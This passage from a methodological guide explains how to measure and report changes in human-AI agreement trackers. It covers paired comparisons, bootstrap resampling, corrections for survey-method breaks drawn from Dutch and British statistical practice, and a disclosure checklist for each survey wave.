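In a tracker with few anchor questions, the number of questions usually limits precision the most. In the earlier example, the changes on the 20 shared questions had a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error of the average change was about 0.018. That gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way and a smallest detectable change of about 5 points. With the 50 trend questions in the design above, the smallest detectable change is 3.2 points. Detecting a 2-point change would take about 125 questions.

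These figures depend on using the same questions in both waves. If agreement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, using a different set of 20 questions in each wave would give the change a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/20), or 0.047. A paired comparison subtracts the old score from the new one on each question, so if a question is equally hard to match in both waves, its difficulty cancels out.

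Pairing works the same way when comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant when analysts treat them as independent, but by only 8 points when analysts compare the models problem by problem. Averaging over repeated runs as well reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Better graders help less. In Kaplan's tests, the AI grader caused only 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

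The 0.018 already includes sampling and run-to-run noise that affects one question at a time. It leaves out errors that all questions share, such as a wave that happened to recruit people who agree with the model on everything. If resampling the respondents alone gives a standard error of 0.012, the total is at most about √(0.018² + 0.012²) = 0.022. To calculate the total directly, the analyst resamples everything together:

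1. Draw respondents with replacement, keeping each person's answers to all questions in both waves together.
2. Draw questions with replacement, keeping the human and model answers from both waves attached to each one.
3. For each question drawn, draw from the model's repeated runs.
4. Recalculate the weights, the scores and the four parts of the change.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

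This is conservative, because the noise in a single answer enters through more than one of the draws. If a claim concerns only these particular questions, the analyst can skip the second step.

As in the joint regression, related answers have to stay together, or the standard error will be too small. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, does this for repeated runs by resampling whole groups of answers. With few questions, though, the resampling can become unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 questions with 84 responses to each. For one effect, the p-value was 0.025 with a standard formula that assumes a large sample and 0.18 with a bootstrap that resampled whole questions. The effect kept its direction in 99.5% of the resamples, and the paper attributes the higher p-value to a few unstable ones. Twenty questions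 are too few to determine which p-value is more accurate.

### Repairing an existing series

Many trackers will have started without these features. How much a team can repair depends on what it kept.

If only the scoring changed, the team can recalculate agreement for every wave from the original answers. If the individual human answers were kept, it can also reweight them and score any available model against them, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-5 and survey waves up to two decades old. Published percentages are enough to score a model against the overall results, but not to reweight them.

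A team can still separate model change from population change when the old model is gone and nobody saved its answers. Suppose the old model scored 80 in wave 1 and the new one scored 86 in wave 2, on the same questions. The team can score the new model against wave 1's human answers, and suppose it gets 85. Measured against those answers, the model change is +5, and changes on the human side account for the other +1.

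The reverse order requires the old model's score against the wave 2 public, which nobody can calculate now. If people's answers moved by 2 points on average, that score changed by at most 2 points, so it lies between 78 and 82. This puts the model change on the new public between +4 and +8. The team can report that the new model raised agreement by at least 4 points in either order.

Changes in survey method are harder to repair. In 2005, the Dutch crime survey switched from face-to-face interviews to a mix of telephone and face-to-face interviews. It also adopted a new questionnaire, and there was no money for a parallel run of the old and new methods. The estimated number of offences jumped just as the government was trying to reduce crime. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, Statistics Netherlands separated the jump from real change with a time-series model, which assumes that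 the true trend is fairly smooth and estimates a one-time step at the switch. Later redesigns had a parallel run; in 2008, for instance, about 6,500 people answered under the new method and 19,000 under the old one.

The time-series approach needs enough waves on both sides of the switch to establish a trend, and its estimates change as new waves arrive. With only one wave before and one after, it cannot separate the step from real change. A late parallel run is better if the old questionnaire and recruitment method are still usable.

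Once the team knows the size of the step, it can adjust the older figures, which statisticians call backcasting. Suppose 60% of people say yes by telephone and 50% on the web. Subtracting 10 points from every old telephone figure would turn an earlier 8% into −2%. Van den Brakel and colleagues describe an alternative for percentages that scales the adjustment by $h(1-h)$, so the correction at 8% is

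$$-10 \times \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{0.60 \times 0.40} \approx -3.1$$

and the adjusted figure is 4.9%. The team should adjust the human percentages on each question first and then recalculate agreement, because the same shift can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Backcasting assumes that the method had the same effect in the past, which becomes less plausible the further back the series goes. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore think it is sometimes safer to publish only the size of the step when the method changes, though this leaves users to build a consistent series themselves.

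An agreement tracker should report a break and start a new line if it can't measure the jump a change causes, or if the model, the questions and the survey method all changed in one wave and no part of the old set-up was kept. It also helps to make several changes at once and measure their total effect. The Dutch labour force survey was redesigned in 2010 and again in 2012. The first redesign raised estimated unemployment by 55,000 people, and the second lowered it by 2,000. Statistics Netherlands kept publishing on the old basis until the second redesign was complete, so users faced only one revision.

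### What a published trend should disclose

Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton recommend practical measures to ensure that a redesign doesn't surprise the people who use the statistics. In the British case, Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) asks for a full list of the new survey's variables and a published analysis of how its estimates differ from the old ones. For human-AI agreement, readers need the following facts about each wave:

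- **Models:** the exact identifier, whether the provider can redirect it, the query dates, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and the refusal rate.
- **People:** the recruitment source, the numbers of new and returning respondents, response and dropout rates, the weighting targets, the effective sample size, and how many answers the team removed as AI-written.
- **Questions:** the wording, order and weights, which questions each comparison uses, and the number and topics of any unpublished anchors.
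- **Scoring:** the formula, the treatment of refusals, the grader's version and error rates, and any correction for sample size.
- **Change:** each source's contribution and its range over different orders, the smallest detectable change, and whether the intervals cover respondents, questions and runs.
- **Breaks:** the date and reason, the measured size of the step, and any adjustment to older figures.
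- **Planning:** which comparisons the team chose before seeing the data. Timoneda, for example, states that the archived Grok 3 conversations were not part of the plan he had registered in advance.
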